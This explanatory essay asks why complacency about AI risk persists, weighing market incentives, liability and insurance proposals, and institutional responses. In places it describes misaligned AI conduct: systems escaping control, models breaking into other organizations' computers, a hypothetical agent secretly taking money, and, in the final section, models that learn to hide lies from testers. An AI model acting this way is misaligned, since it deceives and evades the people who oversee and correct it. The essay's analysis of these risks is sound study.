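# Why complacency about AI risk is argued to persist: markets, institutions and the belief that someone else is handling it

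## What the charge of complacency about AI risk means

Many researchers, executives and members of the public believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a whole society or of humanity. Some of them also accuse governments, companies and ordinary people of complacency, by which they mean doing far less about the danger than it warrants.

In ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Alex Veiga divides the catastrophes that people fear into misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people use AI to do something terrible, for example when criminals create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. Loss of control means that an AI system escapes human direction. In the usual scenario, the system improves its own design until it is superintelligent, or far more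 capable than any human, and then pursues aims that nobody intended and nobody can stop. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and within a decade the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue objectives of their own. Fears of both misuse and loss of control gained force in 2026, when Anthropic reported that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, and Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. Veiga writes that "no one knows" how reasonable it is to expect a catastrophe.

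### Worry and response

The charge of complacency combines two claims, that the danger is serious and that the response is too small. Someone can believe that AI might kill a great many people but still think companies and governments are already doing what they sensibly can. Someone who thinks the danger is trivial will reject the charge, because the word "complacency" assumes the danger is serious. The charge also depends on a premise its supporters often leave unstated, that a larger response would reduce the danger enough to justify its drawbacks, since inaction would be tragic but hardly complacent if nothing could help.

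"Response" here covers action, such as research, spending, law and restraint by the companies that build AI, but not worry. The charge can therefore hold even where almost everybody is worried, and by September 2026 a large share of Americans were. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

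The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Only 48% wanted a pause in AI development, while 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. If everyone answered both questions, at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity but did not ask for a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar mixture among 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others, but they wanted AI slowed, and very few wanted it stopped completely. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and it is not obvious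 how the country could do that while slowing down.

It would be unfair to call the public complacent based on these polls. A person who wants AI slowed but not stopped may be weighing its medical benefits against its dangers, and a majority that favors safety standards is asking for a larger response. But answering a pollster takes little effort and commits nobody to act, so widespread worry is weak evidence that anyone is doing enough about its cause.

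The writer Darren McKee, interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, gave pandemics as an example of awareness without action. Experts had said that a pandemic was a matter of when, not if, and then one came. McKee thinks the world has not done much more to protect itself since, even though one would expect people to raise their estimate of the danger and prepare for the next one.

### How the charge took shape

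A well-known early version of the charge appeared in 2014, while the film *Transcendence*, about a superhuman machine, was in cinemas. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article for the British newspaper The Independent, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They wrote that experts were not doing everything they could, despite these stakes, and that there was little serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes. They said the world was treating AI roughly as if a superior alien civilization had announced that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity had replied, "Call us when you get here, and we'll leave the lights on."

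The same article also went by the title *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge used in its notice *Complacency in the face of AI risk*. CSER is one of the four institutes the article names as exceptions, and Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on its advisory board (University of Cambridge, 2014). People attached to a small field were therefore asking for more work in that field, though this does not make their complaint false.

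The comparison with aliens leaves out the hardest part of the argument, which is showing that something is coming, and roughly when. A message from space would settle both. Nobody had such a message about AI in 2014, and a skeptic could fairly reply that people do not prepare for an arrival they have not been told about. The comparison does establish that unconcern would be absurd if the danger were certain.

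The tone had hardened by the time of *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). The paper distinguishes skeptics, who doubt how likely or severe the danger is or whether safety research is worth the money, from "AI Risk Deniers", who reject any concern, even about systems already in use. It likens this denial to denialism in history, healthcare and biology, and calls on readers to expose it. The parallel is shaky. Historians can point to a record that anyone can check, but the consensus that AI risk skeptics doubt is, by the definition the paper quotes, that of "the AI Safety community", which people tend to join because they already think the danger is serious.

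In the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid but lose out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and people who deny that the asteroid exists. Tegmark (2023), in the TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, argued that the film parodies the reaction to AI even better than it parodies its intended target, the response to climate change. He described the most influential reactions as a mixture of denial, mockery and resignation, and listed thirteen common excuses, each rephrased as a remark about the asteroid.

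Some people who offer these excuses dispute the facts, saying that there is no asteroid, that it will not hit for a long time, or that it will stop short. Others accept the danger but still refuse to act, saying that the asteroid is valuable, that China might otherwise get it first, or that nothing can prevent the impact. Those who accept the danger are complacent by their own standards, unless their excuse is a good one. Calling those who dispute the facts "complacent" is misleading, because they disagree about AI and may be right or mistaken.

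Tegmark based the comparison on a 2022 survey, which he said found that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Even taken at face value, that figure is a judgment about something that has never happened, whereas astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from observations and well-tested physics.

The essay is stronger on why people who take the danger seriously might still fail to act. Most AI researchers depend, directly or indirectly, on money from the technology industry, though Tegmark also allowed for more innocent explanations, such as the difficulty of foreseeing exponential change or fearing what one has never experienced. He thought commercial and geopolitical pressure also made it hard for companies to stop, since none could pause alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us", and Demis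 Hassabis of DeepMind had advised against moving fast and breaking things, yet neither had agreed to a proposed six-month pause in training the largest models. If Tegmark is right, company leaders may be sincerely alarmed and still change little.

People were still making this complaint in September 2026, when ABC7 Los Angeles reported that two former Anthropic safety researchers had said the existential threats from AI were receiving too little attention.

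### Complacency in recorded arguments

These are the words of a few prominent writers. *Why They Disagree*, by Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), gives some idea of where the accusation sits among other arguments about AI. It analyzes the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long conversations whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The researchers first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

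The corpus covers episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two that were unavailable. Language models summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summaries into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion and the premises that support it. Premises could be facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions or value judgments. Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, did each task independently, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source material and settled the final version. The models also supplied premises that an argument needed but the speaker had not stated. This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something close to it. Of those 209, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

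The models next paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones by different speakers, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then identified root disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement in the pair. About 40% of these concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. Koçak and colleagues illustrate the pattern with Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure. The charge of complacency therefore fits LeCun poorly, at least as he reasons in the interview, because he is not indifferent to a danger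 he recognizes.

Finally, the models grouped chains that relied on the same causal story. One of these stories, "Complacency and denial delay AI safety", came from six chains by six speakers. In this story, people do not viscerally grasp the danger, and the absence of past catastrophe makes them complacent. Researchers and institutions find the risks unsettling, so they rationalize them away, censor themselves or deny them. Development therefore continues without enough caution or safeguards, which leaves few solutions and makes catastrophe more likely.

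Only six speakers made the complacency argument, while twelve told the most common pessimistic story, in which a superintelligence with goals at odds with human welfare eliminates humanity. But on the narrower question of whether precaution is premature or overdue, complacency was the leading pessimistic argument, with six of the thirteen chains. Three other speakers argued that a failure would be irreversible and that humanity tends to respond only to immediate crises. On the optimistic side of the same question, five speakers said that threats such as nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pathogens deserved attention first, and four said that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out more concrete concerns.

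Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation, so the extraction looks dependable. But the chains came from summaries that language models had also written, and one host chose all the guests. Koçak and colleagues did not judge whether any argument was sound, so their count is evidence that the charge circulates among prominent speakers, but not evidence of whether it is true.

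### The three assumptions behind the charge

People who make the charge often blame the small response to AI risk on three comfortable assumptions. The first is that commercial pressure from customers, investors, insurers and lawsuits will make AI companies remove the danger. The second is that governments, regulators and courts will notice the danger in time and act on it. The third is that someone better placed is already working on the problem, so nobody else needs to.

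The assumptions about markets and institutions both rely on self-correction, meaning that ordinary market or institutional pressures reduce a danger without special effort. LeCun came close to the market version when he compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades by improving it. Four optimistic speakers in the podcast study relied on something like the institutional version, reasoning that societies already manage powerful agents with safeguards and laws. Hawking and his co-authors attacked the assumption that other people are handling the risk in 2014, when they denied that the experts were doing everything possible.

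How safe these bets are depends on the kind of danger AI poses. Economists and risk analysts have names for three features of a danger that make self-correction harder.

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Suppose a bar plays loud music until three in the morning. The owner makes money and the customers enjoy themselves, but the family upstairs cannot sleep. The price of a drink does not include the family's lost sleep, so the owner has little reason to turn the music down. Similarly, if a company sold access to an AI model that helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would not be the company's customers or shareholders.

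A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so people provide too little of it. For example, a streetlight on a dark lane with ten houses might cost $1,000 and be worth $200 to each household. The light is worth buying, because the households would together gain $2,000 from it. But no single household would pay $1,000 for a $200 benefit, and each would do best if the neighbors paid, so the lane stays dark unless they agree to share the cost. A lower risk of AI catastrophe would also protect everyone, including companies and countries that had spent nothing to reduce it.

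A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss, named for the thin end, or tail, of a graph of possible outcomes. Suppose a $300,000 house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in any given year. The average loss is $300 a year, but in nearly every year the actual loss is zero, and the chance of going thirty years without a fire is about 97%. An owner who relied on experience alone would decide that smoke alarms were a waste of money and would probably never learn otherwise. An insurer with 100,000 such houses can work out the rate because it sees about a hundred fires a year. There is only one human civilization to observe, and its record so far contains no AI catastrophe, which is what anyone would expect whether the yearly risk was zero or small.

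## The case that markets will correct AI risk

Selling a dangerous product is usually bad for business. Customers switch to a competitor, the company loses value after an accident, and injured people sue. Insurers charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them, and investors who expect these losses push for care before anything goes wrong. This pressure requires no government plan and falls on the people who know the product best and can probably fix it most cheaply. On this view, AI companies are in much the same position as carmakers or airlines.

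Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, argued in December 2025 that customers want safe AI. According to WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, she said that "no one says, 'We want a less safe product.'" Anthropic publishes its models' limits and the jailbreaks that get around their safety rules, and she compared this to a carmaker releasing crash-test results. A video of a dummy flying through a windshield is alarming, but a buyer who learns that the maker then improved the car may be more willing to buy it. She argued that businesses building daily work around AI have no reason to choose a competitor whose model makes up more facts or produces more harmful content, so Anthropic's products set something like minimum safety standards for everyone else. The company's sales give her some support, since Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*,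 reported that its stance on safety was helping it win large business customers.

The investor Marc Andreessen makes a different case for trusting markets. Guzman's *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (2023) reported on his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which urged people to stop "freaking out" about AI and called for large companies and startups to build it as fast and aggressively as they could. He also warned that the largest firms might use exaggerated claims of risk to win rules that shield them from competition. Such rules would weaken the market argument, since customers cannot punish a careless company if they have nowhere else to go. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) summarized his broader manifesto, published that October, as holding that markets "naturally" correct themselves. In January 2026 his venture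 capital firm, a16z, re-released the podcast *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which he argues that open markets, rather than regulation, should shape AI's future.

Andreessen also thinks that fears of an existential catastrophe are misplaced, so he trusts markets only to handle ordinary harms. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people cannot adopt his conclusion without further argument. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* notes that his plan had governments and the private sector managing risks together.

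Yann LeCun uses a comparison with aircraft to explain how a dangerous technology becomes safe. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that people who fear a sudden loss of control imagine something like building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people in it without a test flight, and hoping it doesn't blow up, which nobody would do. He expects engineers to refine AI as gradually as they refined airliners, with objectives built into the system so that it cannot act outside its guardrails. If they fail, he expects them to stop. 21st Century Chronicle quotes him as saying that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it".

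He relies on regulation as well as commercial pressure. The Mary Sue quotes an earlier interview in which he said that most companies are "just maximizing profits", but that rules and laws stop the economy from going haywire and would do the same for AI. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a later talk, also attributes aircraft safety to careful engineering and regulation.

### What the argument needs

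Aircraft accidents have four features that help people learn from them. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty part or a bad decision. Most of the victims are passengers, so other passengers have a reason to care which airline they choose. Crashes happened often enough for engineers to learn from them. An airline and its insurers can usually pay for a crash. Even so, thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made flying safe, as TIME pointed out in an editor's note to LeCun's answer.

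Many AI failures share these features. Suppose an AI coding tool deletes a customer's files. The customer knows which product did it, complains, and may cancel the subscription. The company can afford to compensate the customer, and if the tool fails this way every week, its engineers will soon have plenty of cases to study. AI companies would very likely get better at preventing this kind of failure without special effort from government.

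Markets would be less able to correct the risk of someone starting an epidemic with a model's help. Investigators might never find out that the person had used a model, let alone which one. Most victims would have had no dealings with the company that made the model, the harm might far exceed what the company could pay, and learning from experience would require several epidemics.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which summarizes the research for governments without recommending policies. Private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. In the report's example, someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person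 without consent, and the psychological and social harm to that person is an externality.

Courts could in principle make the company pay that cost, because tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already applies to AI developers. But Bengio and colleagues think it is uncertain whether existing law is adequate. The company that trained the model, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the person who used it may all share responsibility. A victim would also struggle to connect the harm to a particular design choice, since companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. The same secrecy weakens pressure from customers, insurers and investors, who cannot respond to dangers they don't know about.

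The report says only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between what companies have reason to do and what would be best for society, and it does not estimate how large the mismatch is. For the worst harms, simple arithmetic gives an idea of its size.

### When the harm exceeds what the company is worth

Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. A driver with no savings or insurance has less to fear from a lawsuit than a driver with a house to lose. Large companies can pay for most of the accidents they cause, but an AI catastrophe could cost more than any company is worth.

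Imagine a firm worth $100 billion that faces two dangers. One is an ordinary accident that would do $1 billion of harm and has a 1-in-10 chance each year. The other is a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year. Assume the courts work perfectly and make the firm pay for as much of the harm as it can.

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
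| Harm if it happens | $1 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Most the firm could pay | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected liability per year | $100 million | $100 million |

Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its yearly chance, which is the average yearly cost over a very long time. For the ordinary accident, the firm expects to pay for the full harm to other people, so its interests match everyone else's. For the catastrophe, the firm expects to pay $100 million a year against expected harm of $10 billion, so its incentive to take care is 1% of what it should be. The catastrophe's expected harm is a hundred times the accident's, but a firm that looked only at its own losses would treat the two as equally important.

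The gap reduces what the firm is willing to spend on safety. A safeguard that halved the chance of the catastrophe would save society $5 billion a year but save the firm only $50 million. If it cost $200 million a year, the firm would lose money by adopting it, even though the benefit to society would be 25 times the cost.

Customers and investors can abandon a reckless firm even if no court could make it pay in full, but they cannot make its owners lose more than the firm is worth. Its $100 billion value already reflects what investors expect to earn from its customers, so a catastrophe that ruined its reputation, share price and legal position would still cost its owners $100 billion. Customers and investors can only make that loss quicker or more certain.

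Larger firms have a somewhat stronger incentive to prevent a catastrophe. In this example, a firm worth $1 trillion would have 10% of the right incentive, while a startup worth $1 billion that could cause the same catastrophe would have 0.01%.

The best objection to this arithmetic is that the head of an AI company would presumably die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, and not wanting to die is a stronger motive than protecting an investment. This is probably why LeCun finds it natural to say that engineers would decline to build an unsafe system. But the motive works only if the people in charge believe that the danger is real and that their own restraint would reduce it. If they expect a rival to build the same system a few months later, they may see nothing to gain by stopping. The motive is also weaker for misuse, since an epidemic that killed a million people would probably spare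 most executives.

### Speed against safety

Competition can make companies hurry, even though it is supposed to make them careful. Suppose two AI companies each have a model ready to sell, and three more months of testing would make both models safer. If only one company waits, it loses $3 billion of business to the other. If both wait, each loses $500 million from selling later. Both might accept the smaller loss, but neither will wait alone, so both sell their models without the extra testing.

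Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off in the AI industry. A company that delays a release for more testing or invests heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to competitors that put speed first. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well the measures work over time. Governments face a similar choice. Many see AI as economically and strategically important, and they may hesitate to slow their own companies if they think other countries will not do the same.

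Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, has complained that the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and makes things harder for itself with its safety work (Fortune, 2026). He felt this pressure even though he had more reason than most to resist it, having left OpenAI partly because he thought it was not giving safety enough attention.

Lawsuits do not solve this problem either. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil concludes that when one company's advance leads its rivals to move faster and take less care, it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first company liable for the harm that follows. That company has made the race more dangerous without injuring anyone in a sense that a court would recognize.

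### Changing what companies have to pay

Some people who see these problems still think that financial incentives can do much to reduce AI risk, as long as the law makes companies pay for more of the risk they create. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* develops the most detailed version of this idea.

Weil starts with an obstacle that applies even to small harms. Under current American law, an injured person generally has to prove that the company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. When nobody fully understands a system, it may be very hard to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not count deciding not to build the system as a precaution. Weil proposes strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm even without proof of negligence. Courts already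 apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, and they could decide that training or releasing an unpredictable AI system is one of them.

The table already assumed that the firm always loses in court, so strict liability does nothing about harms too large for the firm to pay for. Weil would therefore also change punitive damages, which courts order on top of compensation, to charge companies for a catastrophe in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that shows a catastrophe was possible, the court would add damages that reflect the catastrophe that might have happened.

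In the example, the firm's expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 billion a year, but it expects to pay only $100 million of that, leaving $9.9 billion a year uncovered. If the same flaw also causes a small accident about once every five years, the court could recover the uncovered amount by adding $49.5 billion to each award. The firm could pay that, though it would lose half its value. That prospect would give it a strong reason to remove the flaw before an accident happens.

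But if the small accidents came only once in 20 years, each would need damages of $198 billion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. The plan therefore depends on fairly frequent warning shots, meaning smaller incidents that reveal a larger danger. Weil acknowledges that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce such warnings. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. Weil tries to avoid this by basing the extra damages on how much the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the larger risk, but courts would have to make a difficult technical judgment to apply that rule.

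Existing law is also an obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malicious or reckless behavior and no precedent exists for basing them on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the necessary changes. A legislature can also announce the rules before the first accident, whereas a judge has to wait for a case.

The other part of his proposal would require companies to carry liability insurance to train or release an advanced model, with the required coverage increasing with the model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer would then stand to lose money if the company was wrong about the danger. Weil was still arguing for the plan when Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would defend liability as "the central pillar of AI governance".

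Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, told California's advisers that insurance gives companies a private incentive to measure and predict risk, but probably will not make them bear the costs unless they are also liable. A company that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to buy insurance.

Insurance also has limits. If the law required the firm in the example to buy $500 billion of cover at a fair price, it would pay $500 million a year in premiums, plus the $100 million it already expected to lose. That would raise its incentive to reduce the risk from 1% to 6% of what it should be. It is doubtful that insurers would sell such a policy. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to help the United States develop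 an AI insurance market, which suggests that Allen does not expect a good one to develop without help.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers against disasters. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join the program and pay a fee based on the risk they create. Trout would put liability on the developer alone, because developers can prevent the harm most cheaply. He prefers government insurance to government backing for private insurers, because it would let the government set developers' incentives directly.

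A fee like this can be much larger than anything a court could collect afterwards. The government could charge the firm in the example $10 billion a year, the full expected harm, without anyone needing $10 trillion after the disaster. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof too for risks to humanity's existence, but collecting the money in advance would still give the developer a reason to be careful. However, someone has to estimate the risk to set the fee. The right fee would be $1 billion a year if the true chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, and $100 billion, everything the firm is worth, if it was 1 in 100. The government has no record of past AI catastrophes to help it choose between these estimates.

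### Reputation

Companies could also compete to be trusted. Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises its standards and pushes its rivals to match them. He defends it in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) by pointing out that Anthropic held its model Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. These costly decisions count against the claim that competition always makes companies hurry. But the evidence is a company's account of its own conduct, and it does not show that rivals followed.

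Anthropic's defenses against biological weapons are a better test of whether customers pay for safety, because they mostly protect people other than the customers. Since mid-2025 the company has used classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make such weapons. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) reports that classifiers make up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. It also reports that Anthropic's gross margin is about 40%, which means about $60 of costs for every $100 of sales. Even if all those costs went on running models and every model needed classifiers, the classifiers would cost no more than about $3 per $100 of sales.

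A company whose revenue was growing almost twelvefold in a year could afford this, so the market clearly leaves room for some safety that customers do not ask for. But Dario Amodei said that the classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins and that using them was "the right thing to do", not that they paid for themselves. A competitor with different views could leave them out and keep the money, and most of its customers would never notice. When Daniela Amodei's customers asked for safety, they mainly wanted a model that made fewer mistakes in their own work.

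Customers may also react more to talk about danger than to the danger itself. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that airlines found naming a fear about themselves worse than saying nothing. If AI customers behave the same way, a company that discusses its risks openly could lose business to one that keeps quiet. Kahn's report about Anthropic's success with large businesses suggests that candor does not always hurt sales. But a company's reputation reflects only the dangers outsiders know about, so a company that hid its problems well could have an excellent reputation.

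Dario Amodei does not think reputation is enough. He has urged governments to pass laws against AI-assisted biological weapons, and Observer quotes him calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very difficult to restrain at all. In *'I'm deeply uncomfortable': Anthropic CEO warns that a cadre of AI leaders* (Rogelberg, 2025), he calls for heavier regulation and says that a few companies, including his own, should not be making the decisions about AI.

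## The case that institutions will act once the danger is visible

Many people who trust markets to make AI safe, including LeCun, also trust governments to write the rules. People can share this trust even if they think governments are slow and unwise, as long as they believe that governments respond to harm they can see and that AI will do visible harm before it does irreversible harm.

### Regulation by default

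In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that institutions will act on AI risk once the danger is visible. He was writing for people who already feared an AI catastrophe, and he thought many of them wrongly imagined "an inattentive humanity" that would do little about the danger until it was too late. In one story from 2022, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public loses interest within days, as it would after an oil spill. Barnett agreed with Stefan Schubert, another critic of such stories, that this was implausible, because people understand oil spills and do not expect each one to lead to something worse, but would be far more frightened by a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year.

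Barnett's evidence came mostly from 2023. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain hosted an international summit, and Congress held a hearing on the risks. Leading scientists signed a statement warning of extinction, and others signed an open letter calling for a pause. All this happened before AI had done much harm or had much effect on the economy. Barnett concluded from the timing that impressive new language models had prompted most of this activity, rather than any special push by campaigners. He expected governments to tighten and broaden the rules as AI became more capable and the public became more afraid of losing control of it.

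A skeptic had told Barnett that regulators would never adopt tests good enough to catch an AI system that was hiding its aims. In response, Barnett gave a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035, and a 75% to 94% chance if AI transformed the world before that date. Regulators might require companies to test a model in a simulated world, to question it after altering its internal settings, or to have a second model act as a lie detector. Barnett did not claim that any of these methods would work, so regulators could adopt the rules as he predicted and the rules could still fail.

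Barnett denied that his argument was a reason to relax. He worried more about bad rules than about missing ones, and gave the example of a 1998 American copyright law that banned bypassing digital locks even when the copying was legal. Some critics think the ban discouraged research on encryption. He wanted people who feared AI to improve the rules and work on problems that governments would probably overlook.

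One of his main pieces of evidence was Biden's order, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation does not refute a prediction that runs until 2035, but it shows that a government can reverse direction while AI is still becoming more capable.

### Who made the regulation happen

Several readers replied that the new policies had not come about on their own. One argued that people worried about catastrophe had worked very hard on them, so the lesson was to work harder.

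Another reader suggested looking at places where fear of extinction had less influence. China had regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI by 2023, and the European Union had drafted its AI Act before that fear was widespread. Governments seem to regulate AI for many reasons, which supports Barnett's argument. But the same reader thought Biden's order would have paid much less attention to catastrophic risks without the influence of people who feared them. If so, some AI regulation is likely in any case, but rules aimed at catastrophe may depend on people campaigning for them.

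Barnett's prediction cannot settle whether institutions would act without campaigners, because campaigners will almost certainly keep campaigning until 2035. When a reader raised this problem, he replied that there was little value in predicting what would happen without them. That is fair if the aim is to forecast the future, but someone deciding whether to help needs to know what difference campaigners make. If 30 volunteers fill sandbags whenever a river rises, and their village has never flooded, it will probably stay dry. But that forecast assumes the volunteers will keep filling sandbags, so it is a bad reason for them to stop.

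### The hope that humanity will rally

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, made a bolder version of the argument in June 2025, when Lex Fridman asked him for his p(doom), the probability that advanced AI destroys human civilization. Fridman put his own at about 10%. Pichai gave no number, but said that if p(doom) is high, then at some point "all of humanity is aligned in making sure that's not the case" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the danger, meaning that a larger threat would produce a larger effort to remove it.

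It is less clear how dangerous Sundar Pichai thinks AI is. PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) quotes him as saying that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", and the main part of the transcript has the same wording. But in the version of the passage highlighted at the top of the transcript, he says his optimism "doesn't mean I think" the risk is high. The transcript comes with a warning that it may contain errors, so the quotation is a weak basis for accusing him of knowingly building something he considers very dangerous.

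Both versions of the argument have a gap, because people rally only against dangers they notice. If a town's water contained a poison that took 20 years to make anyone ill, the town could be in enormous danger without anyone acting. Pichai needs a reason to think people will notice a high risk from AI while they can still reduce it.

He is also relying on other people to respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticize him for this in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that policymakers in Washington often think the companies have their AI systems under control, while people in the industry often say that regulation will fix the problem. If so, each group is reassured by work it wrongly believes the other is doing. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt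 the development of the most advanced AI, and their evidence comes from their own conversations, so it does not establish how common these beliefs are. But this could happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest, since a senator and an engineer can each reasonably assume that the other knows more.

### How corrective feedback works

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account of how people might notice the danger in time. He considers AI systems that can plan, understand how power would help them carry out their plans, and outperform the best humans at important tasks such as hacking or scientific research. He asks what would happen if some of these systems tried to gain power that nobody meant them to have.

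Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills, and the agent secretly moves money to its own account because the money would help it reach its goals. An early, fairly weak agent would probably do this clumsily enough for an accountant to notice. Carlsmith calls an incident like this a warning shot. The company would shut down the agent, and the developer's other customers would ask whether their agents might also take money.

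After an AI system causes visible harm, customers, victims and regulators put pressure on the company responsible, whose executives also have their own safety at stake. Companies might recall products and adopt new standards, legislatures might pass laws, and governments might make international agreements. Developers would build the next generation of AI under these new conditions, knowing more about what can go wrong. If that generation also failed, the harm might be greater, but the pressure to fix the cause would be greater too. Carlsmith thinks this corrective feedback could, after a frightening enough incident, lead to measures that seem out of the question beforehand, such as a worldwide ban on certain systems.

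He finds some encouragement in history. Accidents at nuclear plants contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power in countries like the United States, though he thinks this reduction may even have done more harm than good. Countries have also largely avoided cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

Carlsmith's probabilities give a rough idea of how much he relies on correction. He multiplies six estimates for the period up to 2070:

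| Step, assuming the earlier steps have happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
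| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. If the fourth and fifth steps were certain, the result would be about 20%, so he expects something to go right at those two steps in roughly three cases out of four, partly because people would respond to warning shots and partly because some systems might be too limited to do so much damage. He calls the numbers unstable, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even so, his estimates show that someone can take corrective feedback seriously and still find the remaining risk alarming.

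### What corrective feedback needs

Corrective feedback works only if smaller harms come before larger ones, people recognize what caused them, and there is time to respond before the next harm. These conditions may not hold for AI.

Smaller harms might not keep occurring as AI improves, because a more capable system is better at predicting which misbehavior people would catch. If testers catch one model lying 100 times and its successor only five times, the successor may be more honest, or it may be better at lying. Training can make this worse, because a model penalized when caught lying may learn to avoid only the lies that developers would catch. Carlsmith therefore expects warning shots to become rarer as systems improve, whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

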